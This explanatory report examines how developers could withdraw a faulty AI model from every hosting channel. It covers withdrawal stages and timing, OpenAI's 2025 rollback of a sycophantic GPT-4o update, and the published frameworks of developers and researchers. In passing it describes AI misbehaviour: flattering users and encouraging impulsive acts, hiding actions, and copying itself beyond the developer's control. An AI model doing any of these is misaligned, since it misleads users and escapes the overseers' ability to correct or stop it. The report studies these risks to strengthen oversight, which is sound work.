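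If Anthropic warned of a fault while the military was using Claude in a way the company disliked, officials might suspect it of trying to interfere. One executive's question about one operation has already helped persuade the Pentagon that Anthropic might switch Claude off. Anthropic's lawyers might also hesitate over the wording of a warning, because the appeals court treated the company's influence over Claude as a security risk.

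Anthropic could make its warning more convincing by sending the prompts that triggered the fault. The Pentagon's evaluators could then run them on their own copy of the model, without giving Anthropic access to the network or having to trust its account. This would work well for invented details, which are easy to check, but less well for a fault that appeared only in long tasks or with classified data, which Anthropic couldn't reproduce.

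The Pentagon has good reasons to refuse a remote off switch. An enemy might steal it, or the developer might use it because of a mistaken test result and leave soldiers without a system they depended on. A time-limited licence would create a similar danger if it expired during an operation. But isolation doesn't make the model itself safer, and a detail it invented in a list of possible targets could get civilians killed.

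A contract could reduce this risk by requiring the Pentagon to acknowledge a safety warning within a day, run the developer's tests within a few more days, and report whether it had stopped using the model. The military would still decide whether to stop, and might be able to order the developer to keep supplying the model in the meantime. But the developer would at least know that its warning had reached someone able to act on it.

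## How long a withdrawal from every channel would take

A withdrawal from every channel takes as long as its slowest channel, because it ends only when the last copy stops running. An air-gapped military network, for example, could keep running a faulty model for weeks after the public clouds had stopped offering it.

### The stages of a withdrawal

A complete withdrawal has five stages:

1. Noticing: someone recognises that the model has a serious fault.
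2. Deciding: the developer chooses to withdraw the model.
3. Telling: the developer reaches someone at each host who can act.
4. Acting: the host blocks the model, or the customer deletes it.
5. Run-on: copies keep working afterwards, for example until a time-limited licence expires.

Noticing and deciding happen once, and the model keeps running everywhere in the meantime. Telling, acting and run-on happen separately on each channel. If N, D, T, A and R stand for the lengths of the five stages, then:

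time to a complete stop = N + D + the largest value of (T + A + R) on any channel

Suppose a developer takes two days to notice a fault and one day to decide. Its own service then stops in half an hour, a cloud partner stops in four hours, and a bank's copy keeps running for three more days until its licence expires. The full withdrawal takes six days, even if the cloud partner acts twice as fast.

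The four hours between the government's order and AWS's notice in June 2026 mainly cover the time taken to communicate the order and act on it. Amazon's researchers had already noticed the weakness in Fable 5, and the government had already made its decision.

### A worked estimate

The shares and times in this example are invented, and the times are measured from when the developer decides to act. The last column is each channel's share of use multiplied by the hours it keeps running.

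| Channel | Share of use | Stops after | Share × hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 60% | 30 minutes | 0.3 |
| Cloud partners and licensees | 35% | 4 hours | 1.4 |
| Customers' own machines | 4% | 7 days | 6.7 |
| Isolated copies | 1% | 90 days | 21.6 |
| All channels | 100% | 90 days | 30.0 |

The total of 30 hours is an average across all traffic. After the decision, people would use the model as much as if every channel had run normally for another 30 hours and then stopped at once. This assumes that use would otherwise have stayed steady and that nobody would switch channels.

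After four hours, the developer could truthfully say it had stopped 95% of use, but the remaining 5% accounts for 28.3 of the 30 hours, or about 94% of all use after the decision.

If the cloud partners stopped in two hours instead of four, the average would fall by only 0.7 hours. Stopping the isolated copies in 30 days instead of 90 would cut it by 14.4 hours, nearly half. Delays in noticing and deciding add even more time, because all of the traffic continues. A two-day delay in deciding would add 48 hours, more than all the steps after the decision.

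The average can also change a lot if use moves between channels. If another 1% of use moved to the isolated copies when the clouds stopped, the average would rise to about 52 hours.

Share of use is a reasonable measure of danger when each answer carries a similar risk. A model that invents figures for accountants probably does about twice as much damage if people use it twice as much. Share of use is a poor measure for a model that helps with attacks, because attackers would look for whichever copies still worked. If the isolated copies had 1% of the use but 30% of the danger, the average withdrawal time would be about 27 days when weighted by danger, instead of 30 hours when weighted by use.

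Some harm also continues after the model stops running. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to dangerous models, gives the example of a user who has already obtained a design for a dangerous pathogen and circulated it widely. Withdrawing the model might prevent the next user from obtaining such a design, but it can't recover the one already in circulation.

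The last few copies can also be less dangerous than the rest. If vetted staff use a model on a network with no outside connection, they can't easily use it to attack other companies' computers, though its mistakes could still mislead them.

### How OpenAI noticed the fault in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company recognised the problem and reversed the update.

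| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the release |
| Sunday 27 April | The problem is clear by this day; late that night, OpenAI changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | It begins restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version back by morning; paying users are due to get it later that day |

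The details for 29 April come from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The problem was noticed about two days after the release finished, and the episode was over after about four.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update despite the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block a release even without precise measurements.

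Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it quickly changed the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message. This reduced much of the harm within hours, without replacing the model. API customers normally write their own system prompts, so this kind of repair would be harder to apply across other companies' products.

OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the old version of the model, even though it ran the service itself. It made the change gradually to keep ChatGPT stable and avoid causing new problems. Blocking the model would probably have been faster, but hundreds of millions of people would have immediately needed another one.

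OpenAI described only an update to ChatGPT and did not mention its API, Azure or any other host. The rollback is therefore good evidence of how long OpenAI takes to notice a problem and decide to reverse an update, but it doesn't show how long OpenAI would take to get another company to act.

ChatGPT's flattery may also have been an easy problem to notice, since millions of people could see it and many complained. If a model hid its actions, or gave dangerous help only after an unusual prompt, the problem could go unnoticed for months.

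Developers have withdrawn whole models quickly too. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products could have come to depend on either model in that time. They worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw models that their customers have built into many products.

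### What researchers have proposed

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their plan from the way companies respond to computer break-ins. A developer prepares for incidents, monitors its models, acts when something goes wrong, and then repairs the model and reviews what happened. Short of shutting a model down completely, the developer can block particular users, limit how many requests they send, remove a feature or forbid some uses. It can also keep a list of essential customers, such as emergency services, who keep access when everyone else loses it.

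A developer would shorten the deciding stage by choosing its thresholds in advance and writing down who has the authority to act. Toyota let any production-line worker stop the line by pulling a cord, and Amazon has used the same idea in customer service and at AWS. In one of the proposal's fictional scenarios, a model starts giving strange answers between one and two in the morning, and an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential customers. By five, the security team has concluded that someone or something has hacked the service, and its leader orders a full shutdown while the chief executive is asleep.

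The proposal also covers models running on other companies' machines. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a developer keep a record of everyone with access to the model and every place it runs. They also recommend requiring partners that hold the weights to comply when the developer decides to restrict or withdraw the model. Cloud companies and developers should share a plan that sets out their responsibilities and when each must inform the other. These measures would shorten the time it takes to notify the companies involved and carry out the withdrawal, though the proposal sets no maximum time for either step.

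*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) stresses that developers need continuous logging and monitoring to use such measures. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests a direct line to cloud operators, so that they can physically shut down the hardware at the developer's request. That could save hours outside the normal working week, provided that the person who answers knows which machines to stop and has permission to stop them.

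*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular tabletop simulations, in which staff from AI companies, government agencies and computing providers talk through an imagined emergency. A simulation could reveal an out-of-date telephone number or a missing contractual right before a real emergency. It would be less useful for measuring how long a host needs to block a model in every region, because nobody blocks anything during the exercise. A host could measure that by withdrawing a little-used model ahead of its planned retirement, with the customers' agreement.

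These ideas were still far from standard practice in 2026. In July, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) called for separate response plans for developers, the companies that deploy their models, and regulators, and for exercises to test the plans before wide adoption. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that companies offered only part of a full set of off-switch procedures. It noted that Google has special terms on consent and revocation for some models, including Claude Mythos and Fable. These terms could help Google act faster, but they may be meant for revoking one customer's access rather than withdrawing a model from everyone.

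### What developers have promised

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, but they concentrate on testing and safeguards and say very little about how they would withdraw a model.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework describes a separate incident response plan with procedures for judging how serious an incident is, notifying the right teams, containing the harm and finding the cause. The only deadlines it mentions are for reporting incidents to the authorities. It doesn't explain how OpenAI would withdraw a model from Azure or Bedrock, or whether the company rehearses doing so. In a survey response reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI said it aimed to respond "in a rapid, coordinated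 way", which is hard to check without a target time.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a designated officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The officer could insist on a right to withdraw a model, but the policy doesn't require contracts to include one. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing deployment to make a model safer. It updated the policy on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 began to return, and none of the five main changes concerned withdrawals.

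Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to developing internal safety procedures for incidents. The July version omits this commitment, but Anthropic's separate framework for complying with California's law covers how it responds to safety incidents.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, provides for reassessing a model's risks and safeguards after an incident. Google aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious danger that the company hasn't dealt with. The framework describes no procedure for getting other hosts to stop running a model.

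| Proposal or framework | Other companies' hosts | Rehearsals | Deadline for stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Partners with the weights should have to comply | Staff should train for likely and severe incidents | None proposed |
| OpenAI | No withdrawal procedure | Not mentioned | None; only reporting deadlines |
| Anthropic | An officer reviews partnership contracts | Not mentioned | None |
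| Google | No withdrawal procedure | Not mentioned | None |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to explain how they manage systemic risks. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based an example framework mainly on the code and included a section on readiness for serious incidents. OpenAI's framework, which also serves as its public summary under the code, leaves out hosts, rehearsals and withdrawal deadlines. Developers therefore apparently don't have to publish such details, though the code may still require them to prepare privately.

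Developers may have better plans than they publish, and they have good reasons to keep some details from attackers. But they could publish a target time for each channel without revealing much. The commitments they do publish on withdrawal can be very vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy on pausing development at 25%. The company named removal from the market as a last resort but didn't explain what would trigger it or how the company would carry it out.

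### Whether a developer can always switch its model off

A developer can be sure of switching off every copy of its model only if it knows where each copy is and has the right and the technical means to stop it. Hosts must also comply with the developer's requests, and no copy can be in the hands of someone who stole it.

A developer often won't know where every copy of a model is, because customers and hosts can make more. But the developer of a closed model usually gives the weights to only a few companies, which can keep the records that O'Brien and colleagues recommend. Those records could work well for Claude on Bedrock, but not for Cohere's downloadable containers.

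The right to stop a model is also uncertain under most public contracts, but the damages at stake are small and probably wouldn't keep a determined developer from closing its own service. Developers can also exempt safety withdrawals from the availability promises in future contracts. A government order to keep the model running would be much harder to overcome.

A cloud partner has the technical means to withdraw a model from its own machines, which the developer can't reach. To withdraw a model from a customer's own machines, the developer needs a lock on the weights, and it can't add one to a copy that already runs without it.

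Hosts might refuse to act, especially if the evidence is weak or they fear losing customers to a less cautious competitor. But ignoring a clear warning would expose them to lawsuits. AWS acted within hours in June, though a government order backed the request.

Stolen copies would be the hardest to withdraw. O'Brien and colleagues warn that an attacker could steal the weights, or a model might one day copy itself to other machines, and the developer would probably have no control over those copies. A thief would still need expensive hardware to run a large model for many users, and most of that hardware belongs to cloud companies. These companies could check the identity of anyone renting large numbers of chips and help trace the model after an attack, though a thief who already had enough hardware wouldn't need to rent any.

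These objections show that a developer cannot always stop every copy. A defender could reply that the developer rarely needs to, because stopping nearly all use removes most of the danger. In the worked example, an emergency withdrawal leaves an average of 30 hours of use. With 60 days' notice on the developer's own service and six months on every other channel, the average would have been about 108 days, more than 80 times as long. For a model that invents figures, the emergency withdrawal would prevent nearly all of the harm allowed by the ordinary schedules.

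A near-complete stop also helps against many attackers, since most people who misuse a public chatbot don't have access to a bank's server or a stolen copy. It is a much weaker defence if the model can help a small group build a biological weapon, because one working copy might be enough. Before release, a developer has to decide to keep such a model off any channel it couldn't close in time.
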